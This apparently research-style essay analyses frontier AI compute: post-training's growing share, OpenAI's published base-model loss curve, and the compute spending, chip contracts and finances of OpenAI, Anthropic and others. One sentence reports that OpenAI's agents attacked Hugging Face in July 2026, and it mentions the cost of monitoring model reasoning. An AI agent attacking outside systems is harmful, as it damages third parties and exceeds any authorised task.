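OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's prediction about the compute used to train the model was probably right, though the release doesn't confirm it. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI had fixed its pre-training problems, which makes a larger base model more likely. The base-model losses that OpenAI has published are also relevant to whether the base model is larger. The prediction also sets a low threshold relative to OpenAI's budget. GPT-4.5 probably cost less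 than $500 million to train, while forecasts put OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $19 billion for 2026. However, a budget of that size doesn't prove that OpenAI carried out a large training run.

### The claim that 80% of training compute goes to post-training

The newsletter Signal to Noise stated in early 2026, without giving a source, that 80% of the compute for training frontier models now goes to post-training. Post-training would then use four times as much compute as pre-training, a far higher ratio than xAI's chart showed for Grok 4.

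*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes a Scale AI executive who said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Scale AI sells data and tasks, so this is evidence of a shift in what its customers order, not in how they use their chips.

The nearest match is a chart by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Lambert reproduces. It covers all the computing of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, including what they use to serve customers. Between early 2024 and the end of 2026, pre-training falls from 67% of the total to 7%, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. Counting only those two categories, post-training's share rises from 7% to 89%, so it would have passed 80% during that period.

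These are an analyst firm's estimates, and the later quarters are projections. They also cover whole companies, where the post-training share can be much higher than for any one model. If a company pre-trains one base model with 100 units of compute and then post-trains it ten times at 40 units each, for experiments, specialist models and several releases, post-training takes 400 of the 500 units, or 80%. But each release used 100 units of pre-training and 40 of post-training, so its post-training share is only 29%.

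The 80% figure is therefore plausible but unconfirmed as a rough guess about how OpenAI and Anthropic use their research chips, and it should be rejected as a description of how a typical frontier model is trained.

The length of the tasks makes it more plausible that reinforcement learning takes so much chip time. Lambert shows data from Microsoft AI on a million rollouts from one day of a production run. The median mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes and one turn. The median web research task took 51 minutes and 89 turns, and the median software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns.

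Some of the compute goes to monitoring models. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models' reasoning takes about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. When this monitoring covers rollouts, it adds to the chip-hours and dollars that post-training consumes, but the model being trained learns nothing more from it.

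## What base-model loss reveals about pre-training at OpenAI

The growing share of compute that goes to post-training doesn't show whether base models were still improving. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published direct evidence in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the loss of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and of an unreleased internal model. The loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 at the end of 2025, but it has fallen quickly since.

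Pachocki wants developers to use this measure to set common limits on how far they push their models before they can monitor and understand them better. He judged that this outweighed giving competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress.

### What OpenAI measured

Each base model predicted the next token throughout a fixed sample of code from OpenAI's own codebase, held out from training. Pachocki's chart shows their log-perplexity, which is another name for loss. OpenAI had used this kind of test for some time. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the company judged GPT-4.5 on internal code because models had often seen public test questions, or close variants of them, during training. The chart leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because Pachocki considers code a poor test of models trained on the data OpenAI used for them.

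The post gives three values in its text and the rest in the chart. Microsoft has since tested its own base model, MAI-2 Base, on the same code.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

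The last column is one divided by the perplexity. Code is much more predictable than prose, so these values can't be compared with Chinchilla's perplexity of 7.16 on Wikipedia.

Pachocki describes a language model as a compressor, so its loss can be converted into a file size. Dividing the loss by ln 2 gives the average number of bits needed to store a token using the model's predictions, which is about 1.31 for GPT-4 and 1.10 for the newer model with a loss of 0.76. A million tokens of similar code would take up about 164 kilobytes with GPT-4's predictions and 137 kilobytes with the newer model's, a saving of 16%.

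### A long flat stretch and a steep fall

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The larger GPT-4.5 was the exception. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and the drop in loss from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was very large. On this reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, and better base models have contributed a lot since then.

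In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimated the change by fitting two connected straight lines to the published values. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Neither slope describes a steady trend. At 0.022 a year, the first line falls by about 0.07 between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and February 2026. But loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, in less than four months. The first line therefore averages one early drop with a long period of almost no change. The second line covers only about nine months of releases.

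GPT-4.5 reached a lower loss in the middle of the flat stretch, so a larger pre-training run still produced a better base model. OpenAI chose not to spend that much again on pre-training for GPT-5. If Kourabi and Patel are right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, some of the points on the chart may describe much the same base model, and loss would have stayed flat mainly because OpenAI kept reusing it.

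Part of the fall in loss in 2026 was also a recovery. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, according to thezvi, so OpenAI took more than a year to match its own best result. In April 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as "a new base, as a new pre-train", as quoted on the web page *GPT 6*. Loss had already started to fall with GPT-5.3, so OpenAI must have improved its base model before then too, either by training another new one or by training an old one further.

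From GPT-4 to the model with a loss of 0.76, loss fell by about 0.04 a year, roughly a quarter of METR's recent rate. That average better reflects pre-training progress over several years, but the recent rate is better evidence of what OpenAI can do now.

### More compute, better methods or different data

Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI automating the work, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. He doesn't divide the credit between research and compute. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, doesn't either, and credits the model to years of research and "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

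A scaling law can show how much compute the fall in loss would have taken without better methods, but the answer depends on the floor, the loss that even a perfect model would have on this code, which Pachocki says nobody knows. The table uses the rate from the corrected Chinchilla formula, in which the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by 34% for every tenfold increase in compute. The second column covers the fall from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76. The third goes on to 0.69, the middle of the range where Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities to appear.

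| Assumed floor | Extra compute, 0.91 to 0.76 | Extra compute, 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.3 | 4.9 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 13 times | 5.8 times |
| 0.6 | 41 times | 25 times |

DeepMind fitted the formula to its own models and text, so the rate for OpenAI's code could be quite different. Even with that rate fixed, the same fall in loss could represent anything from a modest increase in compute to a very large one, depending on where the floor is. At METR's recent rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months, but progress will slow if the floor is close. Pachocki expects each small improvement near the floor to bring a larger gain in ability.

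Better methods alone could account for every figure in the second column. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, which would compound to nearly 50-fold in the three and a half years after GPT-4. If OpenAI made such gains while its loss stayed flat, it must have used them to make base models smaller or cheaper instead of better. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would largely settle the question, because a fall in loss at constant FLOP would have to come from methods or data.

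A change in the data could lower this loss without making the model better at much else. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) compared training corpora and found that models scored higher on a benchmark when the words in their training text more closely matched those in the benchmark. Word counts alone predicted much of the difference. If OpenAI raised the proportion of code in its training data, its models would probably have become better at predicting OpenAI's code even with the same compute and methods. Raschka names the amount of code in the mix as one of the unglamorous choices that may bring some future gains.

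Mid-training, which raised Olmo 3's coding scores with relatively little text, could have a similar effect. Pachocki acknowledges that newer methods can blur the line between training phases. If OpenAI has moved more code into the last stages before it measures a base model, some of the recent fall in loss came from a short, cheap stage rather than from larger pre-training runs.

### Could the shape of the curve be an artefact?

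Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, according to thezvi, who thinks this is unlikely but possible.

One suspect is the tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one called cl100k. OpenAI replaced it with o200k, which has about twice as many tokens in its vocabulary, and OpenAI lists GPT-4o and o4-mini among the models that use it. A tokenizer that fits more text into each token gives the model fewer but harder predictions, so loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. Suppose the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code. A model exactly as good as GPT-4 would then score:

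0.91 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.96

If OpenAI didn't correct for the change of tokenizer, a later model that scored 0.91 would have been better than GPT-4. The flat stretch would then understate progress, and the 7.1-fold estimate of the acceleration would be too high. But OpenAI switched tokenizers with GPT-4o in 2024, so that switch can't explain a fall that started in 2026. A tokenizer change could explain the fall only if OpenAI made another one around GPT-5.3.

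Measuring loss in bits per byte, as Magic does, avoids the problem:

bits per byte = loss per token × number of tokens ÷ (number of bytes × ln 2)

The sample is also small, as OpenAI admits. The main problem is probably that a small sample from one company can't represent all code, let alone all text. Random error is probably a smaller problem, because every model predicts the same code and an unusually hard file raises all their scores. If the sample had 100,000 tokens and the gap between two models had a standard deviation of 1 across tokens, the standard error of the average gap would be only 0.003. Tokens in the same file are related, so the true error would be larger. If they were equivalent to only 1,000 independent observations, the error would be 0.03. That is still only a fifth of the fall from 0.91 to 0.76, but it would make year-to-year changes of 0.02 during the flat period impossible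 to distinguish from noise.

Contamination is harder to rule out. OpenAI keeps the test code out of training, but it publishes some of its software, including its tokenizer library, and copies or near-copies of internal files could reach the training data through public websites. Newer models also have an advantage if the sample includes code that uses recent libraries, because a model trained in 2026 will have learned conventions that one trained in 2023 could not have seen. And if OpenAI's programmers wrote some of the code with help from earlier GPT models, later models trained on similar output may predict it better. These effects would lower the loss gradually as training data became more recent, so they explain a sharp turn at the start of 2026 less well, unless OpenAI changed its data then.

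The best test of Ord's concern would be to score the same models in bits per byte on several other collections of text and code. If the bend appeared at about the same time in every collection, neither the tokenizer nor the choice of sample could explain it.

### Abilities that loss does not capture

Pachocki links lower loss to new abilities. GPT-3.5, with a loss of 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models became much more capable in cybersecurity and mathematics. The company had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year, and it began to get groundbreaking results after switching to the model with a loss of 0.76. He adds that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

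thezvi accepts the account but questions the causal claim, since loss and almost everything else about the models have improved over time. The flat stretch gives the clearest reason for doubt. Base-model loss hardly moved in 2025 outside GPT-4.5, yet OpenAI's best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities rose from 147 for o3 in April to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December. Two models can have similar base-model losses and very different abilities after post-training.

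One weakness of perplexity as a measure, according to Pachocki, is that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but does not lower its perplexity. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. A model can predict code well because it has learned common mistakes along with everything else.

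The mathematical results probably needed both pre-training and post-training. OpenAI's models could already reason at length before 2026, but the breakthroughs came only with a better base model. This fits the chess experiments, in which better pre-training made reinforcement learning more productive. However, OpenAI's results are a single case, and the company may have changed its post-training at the same time.

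### Whether other developers' base models also improved

Microsoft has published the only other score on OpenAI's test. In a statement that thezvi quotes, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported 0.819 for MAI-2 Base and said it was close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies used the same tokenizer and code, so the scores are directly comparable. Suleyman calls this a special case and says comparisons between other developers will need to use bits per byte and different test data.

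Microsoft reached the same level, which makes contamination a less likely explanation for OpenAI's progress up to GPT-5.6. This evidence isn't fully independent, since Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and has had access to its technology. It also doesn't apply to OpenAI's later drop to 0.76. One score can't show whether Microsoft's pre-training had ever paused or recently sped up.

DeepSeek provides a better comparison over time, although it has not released a similar series of losses. It kept V3's base model through V3.2, then roughly tripled pre-training compute for V4-Pro. OpenAI similarly reused a base model before replacing it, but DeepSeek's increase in compute does not show how much its base model improved.

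If Kourabi and Patel are right that OpenAI's rivals kept gaining from larger pre-training runs, the pause may have been largely limited to OpenAI. Loss figures from Google and Anthropic could confirm or refute this, even if each company used its own test data, because each company's models need to be compared only with one another. thezvi called on both companies to publish the figures, but noted that Anthropic had recently gone public and was in a legally restricted quiet period until 14 December, which could make it risky to release a new measure of its progress.

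## Where laboratories' compute money goes and what limits its growth

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent only 9.6% of its research compute spending in 2024 on the final training runs of models it released, and the rest on work that customers never use directly. They made the same calculation for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

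| Developer | Period of spending | Research compute | Final training runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |

Developers spend money on a model months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu compared each period of spending with the models released one quarter later. For most models, they estimated the FLOP and converted them into dollars at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

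### How reliable the shares are

The $5 billion estimate for OpenAI's training and research compute in 2024 rests partly on an assumption. Press reports listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the $1 billion was only one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI had spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the research compute bought in 2024 at $2 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share for final training runs would be about 8%. If it didn't spread the cost, the share would be about 12%.

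The cost of the final runs is much less certain, and most of it comes from GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The middle of each range gives a cost of about $390 million:

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

The estimated cost of final runs is $130 million using the low end of every range and $1.2 billion using the high end. Even the highest figure is only about a quarter of OpenAI's spending on research compute, so the finding that final runs took a minority of the money is solid, though the 10% figure is uncertain.

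MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is probably too low, because the total still includes MiniMax's research spending on video.

Estimates of MiniMax's spending also conflict. Epoch AI elsewhere lists $142 million of research compute for the first nine months of 2025 alone, almost exactly the figure Denain and Wu give for twelve months. Both can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing in the last quarter of 2024. If it spent more, its share for final runs was below 22.6%. Z.ai's share may also be too high, because its $216 million covers only fees paid to outside suppliers, and Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment.

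All these percentages are shares of spending, and final training runs account for a larger share of the FLOP. If chip utilization is twice as high in final runs as in experiments, final runs that take 10% of the spending account for about 18% of the FLOP.

### What the rest of the research budget buys

The rest of the budget pays for small experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and what Epoch AI calls derisking runs, which are rehearsals for the final run. Much of this spending goes to finding out what doesn't work. A competitor that learns what works from a published paper, a rumour or the behaviour of a finished model can skip many of the experiments. Denain and Wu therefore expected developers behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, though by Anthropic's account it had unusual help, having extracted more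 than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, which doesn't fit. The comparison is inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the errors are so wide.

### OpenAI's accounts

Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* has since provided better figures for OpenAI's total spending, taken from audited financial documents he had seen. He says the Financial Times independently verified them.

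| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Cost of revenue, mainly serving customers | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

Spending on research and development, which includes researchers' and engineers' pay as well as compute, rose about 2.5-fold. The published figures don't separate pay from compute, but Epoch AI's figure of $5 billion for research compute would be 64% of the 2024 total.

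In 2025, OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, $10.59 billion that it recorded as research and development, which was 55% of its total R&D spending. Zitron thinks this was most likely the cost of training models, but it probably includes experiments too. The other $8.59 billion has to cover staff, data and any research compute that OpenAI rented from other companies. OpenAI had projected spending about $9 billion on research compute for the year, so it probably spent more than planned.

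Research's share of OpenAI's expenses fell from 63% in 2024 to 56% in 2025 because the costs of marketing and of serving customers grew faster.

### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must publish before it sells shares in the United States. A week later, it added third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

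Anthropic's IPO filing gives the total cost of compute and infrastructure and the cost of serving paying customers. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, estimates how much of the rest went to free users and how much to research.

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | filing |
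| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | filing |
| Cost of revenue | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | filing |
| Free access to Claude | at most $0.12 billion | at most $0.64 billion | estimate |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $1.20 billion | at least $5.93 billion | estimate |
| Paying customers' share of compute | at most 44% | at most 27% | estimate |

The shares in the last row are upper limits because they include the whole cost of revenue, as if all of it were compute. Adding free users raises the maximum for all customers to about 49% in 2025 and 34% in 2026. At least two thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 therefore went to training, research and internal use. In dollars, that was nearly five times as much as a year earlier.

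Internal use includes running Claude for Anthropic's own staff, which is inference even when they are using it to develop the next model. The published figures also don't separate pre-training from post-training, so they can't confirm SemiAnalysis's estimate that post-training has come to dominate research compute at OpenAI and Anthropic.

An earlier press report of Anthropic's compute spending roughly matches the company's prospectus. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The prospectus puts that year's compute spending at $7.3 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal article that thezvi quotes. The two figures may not cover quite the same costs, but they differ by only 7%, which gives some reason to trust similar reports about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

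Anthropic's compute spending then rose to $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Over the first nine months of the year, compute and infrastructure made up $18.8 billion of the company's $34.5 billion in operating expenses, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

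Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion over those nine months is a misleading measure of its costs. Of that loss, $94.3 billion reflects a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares, and involved no payment. The operating loss was $1.3 billion.

### Research and customers compete for the same chips

The accounts can be used to compare how developers divide compute between research, which includes all training, and customers. The OpenAI figure for 2026 is based on a forecast of $19 billion for research compute and the company's commitment to spend about $50 billion on all compute.

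| Developer and period | Research share of compute spending |
|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 79% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 50–62% |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 38% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% |

The range for OpenAI in 2025 reflects two sources. Epoch AI concludes from press reports that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference, but OpenAI recorded 62% of its $17.2 billion in payments to Microsoft as research and development. Neither figure is exact, because OpenAI also rented compute from other companies. The 2026 figure is the least certain because it relies on two separate forecasts.

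Z.ai and MiniMax had few customers to serve, so almost all their compute could go to research. OpenAI serves about a billion people, and its research share seems to have fallen as its products grew, though its research spending in dollars rose every year. Anthropic's research share rose, although its revenue grew 14-fold.

Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool for all workloads. It said in its filing that "customer demand exceeds available compute", so it could have sold more than it did. Tom's Hardware infers that a shortage of chips, as well as better efficiency, held down Anthropic's cost of serving customers.

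Every chip that Anthropic uses for training therefore also costs it the revenue that chip could have earned from customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $6.84 of revenue for each dollar it spent serving customers. After serving costs, payments to the cloud companies that resell Claude, and marketing, it kept 66% of its revenue, or about $4.50 per dollar of serving. At that rate, a $500 million training run would mean giving up more than $2 billion. This estimate uses an average and probably overstates what additional customers would have paid, since Anthropic has reason to serve the most profitable ones first. Anthropic still gives most of its compute to research, which suggests that it expects better models to earn far more later.

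### Ordering chips a year or more ahead

Anthropic can't quickly resolve the trade-off by buying more chips, because it buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. The chips it used in the first half of 2026 came mostly from orders it placed between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was $1.16 billion. By the time the chips were running, revenue was 14 times higher and Anthropic didn't have enough chips.

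A developer that underestimates demand can rent chips at short notice, but it pays more. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its compute spending that quarter. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.71 in the third. Anthropic expects to use more short-term capacity in the near term.

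Because short-term capacity costs much more, Anthropic's compute grew more slowly than its spending. Rental prices have also been rising. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the increase at about 30% in the first months of 2026 and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause.

Overestimating demand is also expensive, because most long-term contracts require Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the chips. Tom's Hardware lists the terms, and the table shows the five largest contracts with stated amounts.

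| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google's TPU chips) | about $161 billion | five years per lease | no, except on default |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | yes, at 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | April 2036 | only if Amazon breaks the contract |
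| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | only for breach or undelivered capacity |

Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which trains Grok, is its most flexible and its riskiest. Once all the capacity is delivered, which both companies expect in December 2026, the contract will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. That is nearly as much as Anthropic's total compute costs at the third quarter's annualized rate. SpaceXAI can also cancel with 90 days' notice, so a competitor could take back a large part of Anthropic's capacity within months.

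Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ because they count different things. *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026), a summary of Reuters reporting in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, gives at least $518 billion over ten years. About 80% of this is under contracts that Anthropic can't cancel or must pay for regardless of use. Tom's Hardware added up all the deals named in the original filing, including upper limits and estimates, and got about $800 billion. A week later, the amended filing gave $895.4 billion, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

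About $447.5 billion of that last total falls before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic spent roughly $22 billion on compute in the previous twelve months, so its contracts imply that this spending will roughly triple in a year, not counting any more short-term rentals. After that, the commitments average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030.

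### Paying for the chips

Anthropic is limited more by supply than by money for now. Its revenue was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter, close to the $69.8 billion it has to pay suppliers over the following year. It also held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September, and was due to receive another $79.4 billion from its share sale in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The cash, investments and share sale proceeds total about $211 billion, roughly three times the year's supplier payments.

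The later commitments are harder to meet. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. If revenue stopped growing, a bill of $116 billion a year would exceed it by nearly $50 billion. That shortfall would use up the company's reserves in a little over four years, before counting salaries or any other expense.

Even if Anthropic has enough cash, delivery also depends on its suppliers' financing. Suppliers have to buy the chips before renting them out, often with borrowed money. According to the amended filing, some of the contracted capacity may not arrive if they can't raise the funds. Chip makers have started to finance their customers too. Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale connected with the stock market listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B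 Debut*.

Money is the tighter constraint at OpenAI. The company expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) takes these figures from a report in The Information, which cited people familiar with OpenAI's finances. Nobody has publicly confirmed these projections.

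OpenAI had about $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, including share-based pay. Anthropic lost $567 million on $17 billion of revenue.

OpenAI plans to grow its revenue until it covers its costs, and forecasts that revenue will triple from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027. If it does, OpenAI's cash burn will fall by only $5 billion, so nearly all of the additional $70 billion will go into higher spending. If revenue falls short, OpenAI will have to raise more money or spend less, and chip contracts are among the hardest costs to cut.

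The plans also keep changing. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it would spend about $600 billion on compute, but a July presentation put the figure at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The presentation also projected a total cash burn of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting the latest estimates for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for 2028 to 2030, or about $64 billion a year. The actual total may well be higher, because spending sped up in the second half of 2026, after the presentation.

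Investors have become more hesitant. By December, OpenAI was still trying to complete a funding round it had already cut to $20 billion, less than half the cash it expects to burn in 2026. It has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. Dina also reports that the company may have to go public at a lower valuation than it wants unless investors become more optimistic about AI.

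### The laboratories' share of the world's chips

Frontier developers can also expand by taking chips from other users. How long they can do this depends on how much of the world's supply they already use. Epoch AI estimates the computing capacity of five laboratories at the end of 2025 in H100 equivalents.

| Laboratory | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
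| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, then calculated their number from the power each type needs. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 and the rental price of chips, gives 1.64 million, only 6% lower than the first.

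The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. In a memo to its investors, OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, or 74% of its own. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less per chip by using Google's and Amazon's chips. OpenAI's estimate could also be wrong. The figures for Google and Meta are uncertain because both companies also use their chips for advertising and recommendations, and Google rents many of its chips to other companies.

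The five median estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by then, but data centres need months to install them. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. On those figures, the five laboratories would have used 38% to 51% of the world's working AI chips. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, openly available models, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

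OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20%, and they have been growing faster than the market. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. If the two companies started at 20% and kept to these rates, their share after t years would be:

share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

It would reach 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after about five. Growth at the other laboratories would use up the remaining supply sooner.

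Some compute is already moving between competitors through deals. By May 2026, Anthropic had agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. The deal gives Anthropic more compute without increasing the total number of chips, but it leaves xAI with less.

The illustration probably exaggerates OpenAI's physical growth. OpenAI forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its power capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. More efficient chips would still make its computing power grow faster than that. Both rates cover only two or three years, which is too short to establish a trend.

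Once frontier developers use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the total supply. Companies were on course to spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling compute every year would then require this spending to more than double annually, even as chips get cheaper. It thinks this would be possible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

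Compute would keep growing even if spending levelled off, because companies would still install new chips each year and each generation would do more arithmetic per dollar. Researchers could also keep training new models on existing chips, and the results would then depend more on how well they used those chips.

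## How far spending explains the pace of improvement

A developer can improve its models by buying more compute or by getting more out of the compute it has. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying physical training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. A developer that doubles its compute and finds a way to get the same results with half the compute has four times the effective compute. How far spending explains the pace of improvement depends on the relative size of these gains, and on whether researchers could have found the better methods without the extra compute.

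### Spending, chips and methods

Growth in effective compute has three factors:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Spending and compute per dollar are fairly well known for OpenAI. It planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 total, according to Epoch AI, and chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Multiplying the two gives a 3.9-fold increase in computing power, close to OpenAI's fourfold growth in each of the two previous years.

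These figures cover all the company's compute, including what it uses to serve customers. They may also understate the growth in its capacity for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that chips' total capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The faster rate may be more relevant to generating rollouts.

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, collects the main estimates. His 2024 study found that the compute needed for a given level of performance in pre-training fell by a factor of 3 a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 after an update to the data. A study he published with colleagues in December 2025 estimated an annual fall by a factor of 6, with a range of 2 to 50 across model families.

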